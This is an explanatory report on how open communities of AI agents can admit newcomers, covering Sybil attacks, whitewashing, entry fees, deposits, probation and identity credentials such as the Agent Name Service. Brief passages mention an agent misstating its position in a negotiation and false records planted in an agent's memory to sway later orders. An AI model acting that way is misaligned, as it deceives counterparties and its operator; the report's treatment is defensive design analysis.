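# Admitting AI agents to open communities: entry checks and probation

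## What it means for an agent to join an open community

An open community of AI agents is a shared online setting, such as a marketplace, a software project or a discussion site, that accepts agents from outsiders. An agent is a software system in which an AI model plans, acts through tools and reacts to the results. Joining resembles opening a trading account or starting a job. Someone applies, someone else decides, and the applicant usually begins with less freedom than existing members. Agents differ from human applicants in that an owner can copy an agent in seconds, rename it or replace its model overnight, and a fine or dismissal is no penalty to the software itself.

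Until recently, the question of joining hardly arose, because developers chose which agents a system contained. According to *Governance by Design* (2026), a paper on institutions for internet-wide agent societies, most multi-agent systems through 2025 were pipelines in which human developers defined every role, workflow and objective. In CrewAI, a popular toolkit, a developer names a researcher, a writer and a coder, gives each its tools and sets the order of tasks. This had only partly changed by August 2026, when the Gradient Institute delivered a study to the Australian government. For that study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that few organisations deliberately connected their agents to one another. Some elements of an open community do exist. For example,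 agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf within preset limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

### The newcomer and its operator

Suppose a furniture maker runs an agent that buys timber, hinges and varnish, and wants to place it on a marketplace where several hundred suppliers' agents quote prices and take orders. The agent is a newcomer because it has no standing there yet. It becomes a member if the marketplace gives it full standing. The gatekeeper is whoever makes that decision. In this case it is the company that owns the marketplace, but in other communities it may be a committee, the existing members or a program.

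The core of the purchasing agent is a large language model, which does the planning and which the furniture maker probably rents from an AI company. The model runs inside a software loop that Reid and colleagues call the harness. The harness turns the model's text into actions, such as requesting a quote, and feeds the outcome back so that the model can plan again. It can also pause until a human approves a step. More software, called the scaffold, supplies tools and memory. The tools might include a catalogue search, an ordering interface and a means of payment, and the memory might hold last month's prices and the names of suppliers who delivered late. The last component is the instructions, in which the furniture maker sets out the budget, the grades of timber it accepts and the terms it will never agree to.

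*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) divides an agent differently, into model, memory, design patterns, tools and guardrails. Design patterns are ways of organising the reasoning, such as having the model criticise its own draft, and guardrails are controls that limit what the agent can do when the model makes a mistake. The list is useful to a gatekeeper mainly because the paper treats each part as a possible point of attack. A false record in the purchasing agent's memory could influence its orders long after someone planted it. In a long exchange, early instructions, including the budget rule, can drop out of the limited text the model can take in at once. Two agents with the same model can therefore behave quite differently, so the marketplace learns rather little from the model's name.

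One design can also run as many copies at once. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context and acts separately, so the furniture maker could send one buyer to the marketplace or forty. The gatekeeper decides whether forty copies count as one participant.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it does. It may have built little of the agent itself, since the model may come from one company, the harness from an open-source project and the tools from many unrelated developers. The operator matters because it can sign a contract and has money, a business licence or a good name to lose. But a contract does not guarantee how the agent will act. Reid and colleagues describe a gap between what an operator meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while running. A firm that sincerely promises fair dealing may still field an agent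 that misstates its position in a negotiation. This is the basic reason for watching a newcomer's conduct as well as checking its credentials. Probation is a period after entry in which the agent has fewer permissions and the gatekeeper watches it more closely.

### Four kinds of artificial society

Researchers classified agent communities by openness long before language models. In 2001, Paul Davidsson, a computer scientist in Sweden, proposed four kinds of "artificial society", and his scheme still applies.

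| Kind | How an outsider takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Starts an agent and begins interacting; needs nobody's permission | The World Wide Web, counting browsers and servers as agents |
| Semi-open | Brings its own agent, which an institution must let in | Kazaa, a file-sharing service of the early 2000s with a central server |
| Semi-closed | Asks an institution to create an agent of a fixed type on its behalf | A service whose agents hunt for last-minute travel tickets |
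| Closed | Cannot bring or commission an agent | A problem-solving system from a single team of developers |

Davidsson claims that more openness means less control. Open societies are open and flexible but provide little stability or "trustfulness", his word for how far people can rely on the society's agents. Nobody can list the agents in an open society or check whether they keep to its rules. In a closed society, the developers know every agent at design time and can build them all to cooperate, but everyone else is shut out. The two middle kinds offer some of both. In Davidsson's view, a semi-open society gives up only a little openness for a good deal more control, since the institution that admits agents knows which ones are inside and can remove them. A semi-closed society allows still more control, because every agent runs on the institution's servers and its possible behaviours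 are known in advance, but outsiders can no longer bring agents they designed themselves.

Davidsson's argument rests on structure and examples, not measurements. The part about open societies has held up better than the part about closed ones. Keeping strangers out does not make the remaining agents reliable. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from agents miscoordinating with each other, which can happen without any outsiders.

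Kazaa also shows that a gate may give its owner little control over which programs join. The service's central server registered each program that connected and accepted any that followed the right protocol. Its owner, Sharman Networks, earned money from advertising software bundled with the official program, and other developers circulated versions without it. Davidsson and his colleague Stefan Johansson reported that Sharman tried to suppress these versions by getting the sites that offered them shut down, but had little success.

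The furniture maker's marketplace is semi-open in this scheme, as are most communities that people loosely call open. Davidsson had already noted that the institution controlling entry could sort agents by trustworthiness and give the more trusted ones access to more services. Probation adds a time limit to this kind of graded access.

"Open" has a second technical sense, which concerns time. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of methods agents use to predict one another's behaviour, an open system is one that agents may enter or leave at any moment, perhaps without telling the others. A company's private system can be open in this sense even if it admits no strangers. The survey found that virtually all the work it covered assumed a fixed population that starts together, so as of 2017 research on these methods had largely left out agents that join late.

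Researchers also disagree about whether Davidsson's open kind counts as a society. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) requires four properties: agents with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population in sustained interaction. Agents that meet on the internet without a common protocol or a way to settle disputes fail the second requirement, however often they interact. This definition is more helpful for admission, because membership means something only where there are rules to accept and someone who can withdraw the standing gained by accepting them.

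### Which communities have a gatekeeper

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two agents in a deployment share. The tier determines whether an agent that wants to join has anyone to apply to.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and sets all the rules. It trusts the agents because it knows where each one came from. It decides which agents to switch on, but no strangers apply to join, so it needs no gatekeeper in the sense used here. This is Davidsson's closed society. His semi-closed society probably belongs here too, because a single institution builds and runs all the agents, even though each works for an outside customer.

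In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under an agreed framework. The framework combines an agreement about obligations, liability and disputes with infrastructure such as common message formats, a shared identity system and monitoring. The participants may draw up the terms together, or a single mediating party, such as the owner of a marketplace, may impose them. Either way, whoever decides who may sign is a gatekeeper. One example already in operation is the development of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents. Contributors use coding agents to write much of its code, and human maintainers review what comes in.

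In an open environment, no central authority governs the agents or controls which ones join. Each operator can decide only whom its own agent will deal with. Reid and colleagues advise operators to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, because evidence of good character takes many interactions to build up and a hostile agent can manipulate it. In their example, a purchasing agent finds a product-comparison service in a public directory of tools and connects to it. If the service skews its comparisons or quietly collects the buyer's data, no review board can remove it and the buyer has nowhere to complain.

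Entry can still be partly controlled in such an environment. Some participants may adopt common standards and set up registries. Reid and colleagues call this polycentric governance, meaning governance by several independent authorities at once. A registry can keep an agent off its own list, but the agent can continue to operate elsewhere.

A system can easily move from one tier to another by accident. A firm that builds a service agent for human customers may think of it as an internal system. Once a customer sends their own agent to talk to it, the firm is dealing with a newcomer it never admitted and is exposed to some of the failures of the higher tiers.

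### Identifiers and two ways to abuse them

A gatekeeper knows an agent only by its identifier, the name or cryptographic key under which the community keeps the agent's record. The distinction between agent and identifier comes from work on peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal with each other without a central server. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur separated the entity, the actual machine or party, from the identities it presents, and pointed out that nothing forces the two to match one to one.

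In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many independent participants. For example, the furniture maker's rival might register thirty "buyers" that all praise one supplier, and a marketplace that counts endorsements would count them as thirty separate opinions. Douceur proved that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that he considered unrealistic for large systems. Running many agents is an attack only if the operator passes them off as independent, but outsiders often cannot tell whether agents are independent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

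Whitewashing means dropping an identifier with a bad record and returning under a new one. For example, a supplier whose agent took payment for timber that never arrived can rejoin the next morning with a blank history. Whitewashing needs only one new identifier after each offence, but like a Sybil attack, which needs many at once, it depends on new identifiers being easy to get.

### The order of the gatekeeper's decisions

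The first question is therefore how hard it is to get a new identifier. An applicant may face a fee, a deposit, a wait or some other burden. Where there is almost no burden, expelling the dishonest timber supplier achieves little, and every later safeguard has to cope with applicants who can start again at will.

Next, the marketplace has to establish who runs the agent. If it can tie the purchasing agent to a registered company, it knows whom to bill or sue, and it can see that forty identifiers belong to one buyer. The technical standards for credentials that prove this link are mature. But according to Reid and colleagues, in August 2026 there was no widely trusted body to issue them to agents on the open internet.

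The marketplace may then ask which model, tools and instructions the agent uses. It can take the operator's word or demand an attestation, which is a signed statement by hardware or a third party about what an agent is or runs. An admission check is any test of identity, construction or behaviour that the gatekeeper makes before the agent may take part.

No such check shows how the agent will behave when it spends real money with real suppliers, so the marketplace must also decide what the newcomer may do at first. It might cap the purchasing agent's orders at a few hundred dollars a day, allow only purchases that the seller can cancel, and require a person at the furniture company to approve anything larger. A tight cap limits the damage from a bad newcomer but also how much the marketplace learns, since an agent that has bought only hinges has shown little about how it would handle an order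 for a year's supply of oak.

Promotion is the decision that ends probation and makes the newcomer a member. A community can get this decision wrong by admitting an agent that goes on to do harm (wrongful admission) or by rejecting one that would have done none (wrongful rejection). For a given quality of evidence, a stricter standard reduces wrongful admissions but increases wrongful rejections. Wrongful rejections are also harder to notice, because a rejected agent never gets the chance to prove the decision wrong.

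The last decision is how to treat an agent that has changed. Six months after promotion, the furniture maker moves its agent to a newer model, adds a tool for negotiating credit and rewrites the instructions. The identifier and the company behind it are the same, but the agent earned its good record with a different model, set of tools and instructions. The marketplace can let the agent keep its standing, repeat some of the checks or send it back to probation, but it can do the last two only if it finds out about the change.

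## Making a new identity cost something

Trusting every newcomer until it misbehaves is the most welcoming rule a community could adopt, but it protects nobody if new identifiers are free, because a cheat can regain everyone's trust by changing its name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) cites a case from online support groups in the 1990s, in which a woman told invented stories to a group for people with eating disorders. When the members found out and drove her away, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she moved on to another.

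Friedman and Resnick studied how much cooperation can survive when anyone can do this. In their game, members of a large population pair off at random each round, and each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do badly if both defect. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

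| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Player defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting brings one extra point, whatever the partner does. After each round a share *a* of the players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives, so a player stays for 1/*a* rounds on average. Everyone can see the history of every identifier, but a player can replace its identifier between rounds at no cost, and nobody can then tell it from a real arrival. Players also occasionally defect when they meant to cooperate, or the reverse. The average payoff per round is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if nobody cooperates.

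### Why punishing offenders fails

If players had to keep their identifiers, a mild rule would be enough to deter cheating. Everyone, including newcomers, cooperates, but players defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains one point now and loses two in the next round, if it is still in the game. Friedman and Resnick showed that this works when fewer than 30% of players leave each round and fewer than 10% of choices are mistakes. The only losses then come from the mistakes and their punishment.

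With free identifiers, the cheat takes its extra point, changes its name and meets cooperation again. It can repeat this every round.

The players could respond to any defection by all defecting from then on. A new name does not help a defector in a market where nobody cooperates, so the threat works if nobody makes mistakes. But if 1,000 players each defect by mistake once in a hundred choices, about ten of them do so every round, and the market collapses almost immediately. Shortening the punishment to a few rounds does not help in a large population, because a new mistake restarts it nearly every round. A few malicious players who enjoy the disruption would have the same effect.

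### Making newcomers pay their dues

A better rule, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", puts newcomers at a disadvantage. When a newcomer meets a veteran (a player with an established record of following the rule), the newcomer has to cooperate and the veteran may defect. If the veteran defects, the newcomer gets −1 and the veteran gets 2. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, and so do two veterans. If a player breaks the rule, others defect against it under its old name, so it does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

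Veterans do not have to collect dues every time. A random signal, visible to all, decides whether they collect in a given round. The chance should be as low as possible, since dues waste value, but high enough to make cheating unprofitable. To find the minimum, take a very large population and ignore mistakes. A veteran who cheats gains one point. With probability 1 − *a* it is still there in the next round, when it has to play as a newcomer. Suppose veterans are collecting dues in that round:

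- With probability 1 − *a* its partner is a veteran, and it gets −1 where it would have had 1, a loss of two points.
- With probability *a* its partner is another newcomer, and it gets 1 where a veteran would have collected 2, a loss of one point.

The expected loss is the chance of dues multiplied by (1 − *a*)(2 − *a*). Cheating brings no net gain once this loss reaches one point, so the chance of dues must be at least 1/((1 − *a*)(2 − *a*)).

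When a veteran collects dues, it gains one point and the newcomer loses two, so the community loses one point. In any round, a share *a*(1 − *a*) of the players are veterans facing newcomers. Multiplying this share by the chance that the veteran collects dues gives an average loss of *a*/(2 − *a*) per player, so the average payoff is 1 − *a*/(2 − *a*).

| Share leaving each round | Minimum chance of dues | Average payoff |
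|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.974 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.889 |

Over a lifetime, the loss is a little more than half a point per player in every row. Communities with high turnover lose more per round because they have more newcomers, and each newcomer adds about the same loss.

Friedman and Resnick then proved that no stable arrangement does appreciably better. An arrangement is stable if no player can gain by being the only one to depart from it. The proof covers values of *a* below 0.3 and populations so large that some mistakes are always occurring. It first shows that veterans must, on average, expect sufficiently higher payoffs than newcomers, or some players would cheat and start again. It then shows that the most efficient way to create that gap is to have veterans take from newcomers, because the veteran keeps part of what the newcomer loses. More elaborate schemes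 add almost nothing. For example, the community could waive dues after any round without a defection, but such rounds hardly ever happen in a large population.

The burden therefore falls mostly on honest newcomers, whom the community cannot tell apart from returning cheats. Such dues arose without anyone designing them. On eBay, some sellers shipped at once to buyers with a good record but waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and hope to get the other in return. On the furniture maker's marketplace, a new timber supplier might deliver before being paid, or give established buyers a discount on its first orders.

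### Low-stakes starts

Friedman and Resnick remark that letting newcomers begin with low stakes, as probation can, is less efficient than having them pay dues to veterans. In their payoffs, a newcomer paying dues loses two points and the veteran gains one, so the community loses half a point for every point the newcomer loses. If the two skip the deal, or make one so small that it is worth almost nothing, each loses a point, and the community loses two points for every point the newcomer loses. A single low-stakes round is also too little to deter cheating, because a cheat gains one point and gives up at most one by sitting out the next round. The low-stakes period therefore has to last longer.

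By this reasoning, a cap on the purchasing agent's first orders is an expensive way to discourage whitewashing. But the game omits the other purpose of probation, which is to learn what a newcomer is like. Its players are all alike, cheating if they gain by it and cooperating otherwise. Friedman and Resnick say that they treat reputation as a motive for good conduct and leave aside its use as a sign of skill. Real agents differ in ability, and no price on identifiers will deter a fault that the operator does not know about. Small orders can reveal such faults before they do much damage. Dues reveal much less, since an agent that accepts a poor price shows mainly that its operator can afford it.

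So the remark applies only in part. A low-stakes start can be worthwhile while the marketplace is still learning about the agent from its orders. After that, the cap is only a deterrent, and dues or a fee would deter at lower cost.

### Entry fees

An entry fee makes newcomers' dues an explicit price. It discourages whitewashing because a cheat has to pay again for each new identifier, so established members can treat newcomers as well as they treat each other. A fee also wastes less than a deliberately slow registration process, because someone receives the money, while nobody benefits from the hours an applicant spends on forms.

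In Friedman and Resnick's example, no single fee for an identifier both admits poor players and deters rich ones from cheating, because the same fee burdens them differently. A tenth of the players leave each round, so a lifetime of cooperation is worth about 10 points. A unit of money is worth one point to a poor player and a hundredth of a point to a rich one. A poor player can therefore bear a fee of only about 10. A rich player who cheats gains one point and must then buy a new identifier, so the fee has to be near 100 to deter cheating. A fee of 10 is worth only a tenth of a point to a rich player, far less than the gain from cheating.

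They also considered sharing the fees among existing players, so that everyone would on average get their money back. But this would give players a reason to stay after they lost interest, and anyone who expected to leave soon would still lose money. Dues have a similar weakness when some players have much more at stake than others.

Agent operators probably differ at least as much as the players in this example. A one-person workshop might hesitate to pay a $200 listing fee for its purchasing agent, but a fraudster who expects to take several thousand dollars from the first victim would not.

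### Refundable deposits

A deposit is easier on honest operators than a fee, because they get it back. But someone has to decide when an agent has forfeited it. Friedman and Resnick mention that the advantage of a plain fee is that it needs no judge, and they note that people on the internet often distrust central authorities.

The right size for a deposit depends on how much the agent could steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that chooses in each period between honest work for a fee and a single theft, after which it starts again with a poor record or none. To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose a timber broker's agent handles $10,000 of orders in a period. It earns a 10% fee, could steal 60% of the money, and gives up a 5% return on its deposit. If we ignore future business and the cost of doing the work well, theft brings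 in $6,000 minus the deposit, and honest work brings in $1,000 minus 5% of the deposit. The two are equal at a deposit of about $5,260. If a new identity also cost $500, that figure would fall to about $4,740.

The prospect of future business also gives the broker a reason to stay honest, so a smaller deposit may be enough in practice. Even when an identifier is free to create, replacing it can mean losing years of good reviews. But Gatta and colleagues found that a good reputation brings in more orders, which gives the agent both more to lose later and more to steal now. They derived conditions under which the amount it can steal grows faster than the amount it stands to lose, so the temptation to cheat rises with its reputation. A charge set for newcomers can therefore be too small once they have built a reputation, which helps attackers willing to wait out probation.

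Deposits also cost honest agents money. At 5% a period, the broker's deposit of $5,260 costs it about $263, more than a quarter of the fee it earns. The community could reduce this cost by investing the deposits and paying the agents a return.

A deposit system still needs a judge. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for hiring agents through the Ethereum blockchain, gives a comparable role to an evaluator. A client puts the payment for a job into escrow, and the evaluator decides whether it goes to the provider or back to the client. A judge of deposits would have similar power, and both sides would have to trust its rulings.

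### One identifier that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each participant a single "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier that can never be replaced. Players could still use throwaway names, but others would defect against anyone who did, so nobody would have a reason to. Among players with permanent identifiers, the mild rule works again. Players cooperate with newcomers from the start, and poor players are not priced out.

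An intermediary has to make sure that nobody receives two identifiers. This seems to require a list showing who is behind each name, which many participants would not accept. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature avoids the list. Friedman and Resnick explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes its new name on a sheet of paper, seals the sheet in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with its real name.
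2. The intermediary checks that this applicant has not applied before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
3. The applicant removes the sheet, which is now a certified name that the intermediary has never seen.

In the digital version, the name is the public half of a new pair of cryptographic keys. The applicant disguises it by multiplying it by a random number and removes the disguise after the intermediary has signed. Anyone can then verify the signature, but nobody can trace the name back to the applicant.

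Under this scheme, an intermediary that sees a new name appear just after issuing a certificate can guess whose it is, so a careful applicant waits a random time before using the certificate. A cheat can also get extra identifiers by applying in other people's names. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend their identity, and thought that having to borrow one would make extra identifiers harder to get. The intermediary would have a monopoly unless several intermediaries shared their records, so Friedman and Resnick suggested auctioning the role and auditing the winner.

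The community must also decide how widely one identifier applies. An eBay seller's identifier could cover auctions of one kind of toy, all auctions on the site, or all auctions on the internet. With a wider scope, a bad record follows a cheat to more places, but outsiders can also connect activities that an honest person would like to keep apart, such as selling children's toys and sex toys. A furniture maker might object if suppliers in one marketplace could see everything its agents bought in another.

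For agents, the operator is the natural holder of such an identifier. The furniture maker would have one root credential, and each of its forty buyers would have an identifier tied to it. Reid and colleagues recommend at most one root credential per human principal, the person an agent acts for. A reputation system could then disregard fifty endorsements that all lead back to one source. The rule is harder to apply to companies, because a firm might have a separate credential for each employee and a fraudster can set up several firms.

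### Why somebody has to vouch for identities

Douceur's 2002 proof shows that, under realistic conditions, agents cannot replace an intermediary by checking each other. He considered a participant that knows the others only through their messages and must determine whether two names belong to two separate machines. Without an authority, it can either test the names itself or rely on names it has already accepted.

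A direct test sets a task that one machine could not do for two names at once. It might be a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but almost none to check. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with a hundred times that participant's computing power can pass under a hundred names. All the names also have to take the test at the same time, or an attacker can use one machine to solve the puzzle for one name after another without limit. Storage tests work a little better, because the tester can keep asking for proof that each name's data is still stored. But they are effective only if the data fills most of a participant's storage, which leaves little room for anything useful.

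Letting accepted names vouch for new ones is no safer. If any three can vouch for a fourth, an attacker that controls three can bring in as many more as it likes. An attacker with one ordinary machine can also exploit tests run at different times. With 900 honest participants, it can present a different name to each group of three. Each group vouches for the name it tested, so the attacker ends up with 300 names.

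A community without an authority would therefore need participants with nearly equal resources, and it would have to test them all at the same time. It would also have to require that more participants vouch for each identity than there are dishonest participants in the whole system. A marketplace that admits both hobbyists and cloud-computing companies fails the first condition.

Some systems seem to work without an authority but implicitly depend on one. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisations that allocate them. If those organisations changed how they allocate addresses, they could unintentionally remove the network's protection against fake identities.

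His argument shows that an authority is needed, but not how it should tell applicants apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes this gap and reports that, in practice, checking that nobody registers twice takes a manual or in-person process, which can be costly and slow in a large system. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Identity documents are one basis for checking that nobody registers twice.

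Another method is proof of personhood, which establishes that each account belongs to a different human being without necessarily revealing which one. In 2008 Ford and Strauss, two researchers at MIT, argued that bad behaviour online usually comes from disposable identities, not from anonymity itself. They proposed "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person and each receive one online persona. Nobody can attend two parties at once, so parties held at the same time in different cities could serve one system. World ID, which is already in use, scans a person's iris and checks that the same eye has not registered before.

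None of these methods can count agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, notes that an agent has no body to scan and that copying its abilities costs almost nothing. It suggests that a fingerprint of the agent's model, a statement from its operator or a deposit might establish that an agent is unique, but lists the question as an open problem. The model fingerprint looks the least useful of these for admission, because thousands of unrelated operators may rent the same model. Proof of personhood can limit how many root credentials a person holds, but the community has to decide separately how many agents each credential may support.

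### When one operator can start thousands of agents

Friedman and Resnick assumed that each player uses one identifier at a time. An operator of AI agents can use thousands of identifiers at once, which weakens several of the measures described above.

Waiting periods and long forms deter people more than they deter AI agents. A month's wait puts off a person who wants to trade today, but an operator can register a thousand agents in advance and leave them idle, and software can fill in the forms. A fee for each identifier works better because the total rises with the number of identifiers, although an operator will still pay it if each identifier earns more than it costs.

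Dues paid to veterans have a different flaw. If newcomers are paired with veterans at random, an operator that owns a third of the veterans gets back about a third of the dues its own newcomers pay. In a marketplace where agents choose their partners, it can get back nearly all of the dues by pairing its newcomers with its own veterans. The newcomers end up with good records, and the operator loses very little. Dues therefore have to go to someone the operator does not control, such as the gatekeeper.

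Short-lived agents are also a problem. Operators often start an agent for one task and shut it down afterwards, which in the model means a very high *a*. At *a* = 0.4, the formula for the minimum chance of dues gives 1.04. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a single round of dues is too small a deterrent even if veterans always collect. Attaching the record to the operator, who outlasts the individual agents, solves this.

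The best evidence on nearly free identifiers comes from ERC-8004, an open registry on public blockchains where anyone can register an AI agent and almost anyone can review one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 173,473 registrations on three blockchains from the launch in late January 2026 to 13 May. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created almost half of all the agents, and the top 1% of wallets (blockchain accounts) owned 58.5% of them.

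Concentrated ownership does not prove an attack. One account on Base, linked to a platform called Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. A limit on registrations per wallet would have blocked the users of those addresses along with any Sybil operators.

The reviews were more worrying. The registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another wallet. Posting a review costs between a quarter of a cent and six cents, and one top rating was enough to lift the typical agent's average to 90 out of 100. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if the same wallet had first funded them, which was true of 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Shared funding is only suggestive, since unrelated people might receive their first funds from the same exchange.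 But the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, as automated reviewers would.

| Blockchain | Typical cost of a review | Share of reviews flagged | Rated agents with no reviews left after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $0.055 | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | $0.0042 | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | $0.0027 | 92.6% | 86.8% |

The flagged share of reviews was much lower on Ethereum, where a review costs about twenty times as much as on Base. This is consistent with even a small price discouraging abuse, but the three blockchains differ in many other ways that could also explain the gap. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments, so the results are weak evidence of how attackers would behave where there is more money to steal. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each principal instead of each address, and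 making reviewers put up a stake that they lose if a dispute shows the review was false.

Two recent proposals leave identities cheap and try to make extra ones useless. *AgentValve* (2026) describes a payment system that limits the total value honest agents extend to a region of the trust network. An attacker can fill its region with new identities, but they all share one limit. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive ratings from payments, and a provider scores well with a buyer only if paths of past payments connect it to providers the buyer already trusts. They tested this on 66 million past agent transactions worth $6.1 million, with simulated attackers and 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost the attackers 20% of those buyers' total spending, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose.

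An honest newcomer with no connections starts in the same position as a fake one under either system. A first customer still has to take a chance on the timber supplier, or someone with standing has to vouch for it.

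## Checking who operates the agent

Fees and deposits work without anyone knowing who pays them. But if the furniture maker's agent takes delivery of $8,000 worth of oak and the payment fails, the supplier needs to know which company to bill. An applicant can offer five main kinds of evidence about its operator, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it proves | Cost to the applicant | Common ways around it |
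|---|---|---|---|
| A name the agent gives itself | Nothing | None | Give another name |
| A social media or email account | Someone controls the account now | A few minutes | Open, buy or steal accounts |
| A web domain | Someone controls the domain now | Roughly ten dollars a year and some technical work | Register a look-alike domain |
| A verified company or person | A checker matched the applicant to a legal identity | Documents, fees and some privacy | Use a shell company or a borrowed or stolen identity |
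| A signed authorisation | An identified party allowed this agent to do certain things | Managing keys and permissions | Steal the agent's key or trick the agent |

### Names and accounts

Websites already try to sort automated visitors by name. A file called robots.txt lists which programs should stay away from which pages, and many sites use it to turn away GPTBot, which collects web pages for OpenAI. This works only with honest visitors, because an attacker can put any AI system's name in a request (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems*, 2024). A declared name is still useful for directing honest agents to an interface built for them.

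To check that an applicant controls an account, the gatekeeger gives them a one-time code to post from it, or emails them a code to type back. Passing shows that the applicant can use the account today, but not who opened it. In February 2026 Moltbook asked for no more than an unverified account on X. "Sign in with Google" is no stronger evidence unless someone has also checked the person's documents. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) adds that a logged-in session doesn't even show that a person is present, because the customer's software may be doing the clicking.

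### Domains and the Agent Name Service

A domain is harder to abandon than an account because it costs money every year and a real business's customers know it. The Agent Name Service (ANS) is a proposed standard that ties an agent's identity to a domain. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, draft, April 2026) describes the second version, and its authors include engineers at GoDaddy and Cisco.

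Suppose the furniture maker runs its purchasing agent at the domain buyer.oakworks.example. To register the agent:

1. The company chooses a version number, such as 1.0.0, and generates pairs of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private keys secret. It sends the registration authority the domain, the version, the address where the agent takes requests and a certificate request containing a public key.
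2. The authority replies with a random value, which the company must place on its website or in its entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domains. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.
3. The company receives two certificates. One is an ordinary website certificate for the domain, from a public issuer that browsers already trust. The other comes from a private issuer and names both the domain and version 1.0.0.
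4. The authority writes DNS records for the company to publish and adds the registration to a transparency log. The log's operator regularly signs a fingerprint of the whole log. If anyone altered or deleted an old entry, the fingerprint would no longer match the copies that outsiders have saved.

When the agent arrives at the marketplace:

1. The agent presents the certificate that names its version. The marketplace checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date.
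2. The agent proves that it holds the matching private key, since anyone could have copied the certificate. The usual method is for the marketplace to send a fresh random number, which the agent signs. The marketplace checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. A recording of an earlier exchange is useless because the number is new each time.
3. For a large order, the marketplace can also compare the certificate with a fingerprint published in DNS, and ask the log for proof that the registration exists and is still valid.

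The marketplace now knows that it is dealing with the holder of a key registered to buyer.oakworks.example, but not whether a company called Oakworks owns the domain. Courtney and colleagues open with an example of this problem. A company's payment agent is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, and an attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's. The attacker can get a valid website certificate for that domain, because the most common type proves only control of the domain.

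Basic ANS registration doesn't close this gap, because the attacker could also register the look-alike domain with ANS. In the original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the registration authority also validated the applicant's legal entity. The second version makes proof of legal identity optional. This keeps registration cheap, but a marketplace that wants to know which company operates an agent has to ask for more than the basic registration.

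A fraudster could also buy an existing domain to benefit from its reputation. The authority therefore repeats the domain check at every renewal and every new version, and a monitoring service checks for a change of owner. If either detects one, the authority revokes the old registration and records this in the log. If the furniture maker rents its agent from a hosting platform that owns the domain, ANS identifies the platform instead of the furniture maker. The furniture maker can then add its own legal identifier and a signed statement that the platform may register the agent on its behalf.

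ANS is in early deployment. Its specifications are still drafts, and its effect on fraud is unproven. GoDaddy runs a registry where visitors can inspect an agent's certificates and its log proofs (GoDaddy, *Discover Verified*). The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open-source standard.

Some designs don't use domains. In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the operator creates the agent's identifier and records it on a blockchain. Tests on an Ethereum trial network took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees. By itself, such an identifier shows only that the agent holds the same key as before. Information about the operator must come from a credential signed by an issuer, and Xu and colleagues assume that issuers carry out their checks correctly.

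### Verified companies and people

Verifying a legal identity means checking the applicant against an official record, such as a passport or a company register. Organisations can also obtain a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code that stays the same whatever domains they use. If all forty of the furniture maker's buyers carried this code, the marketplace could combine their records even across several domains.

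*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares the link between an agent and a legal identity to a car's licence plate, which can be traced to a driver. The link can also attract business, just as passengers get into strangers' cars partly because the ride-hailing company has checked the driver's identity.

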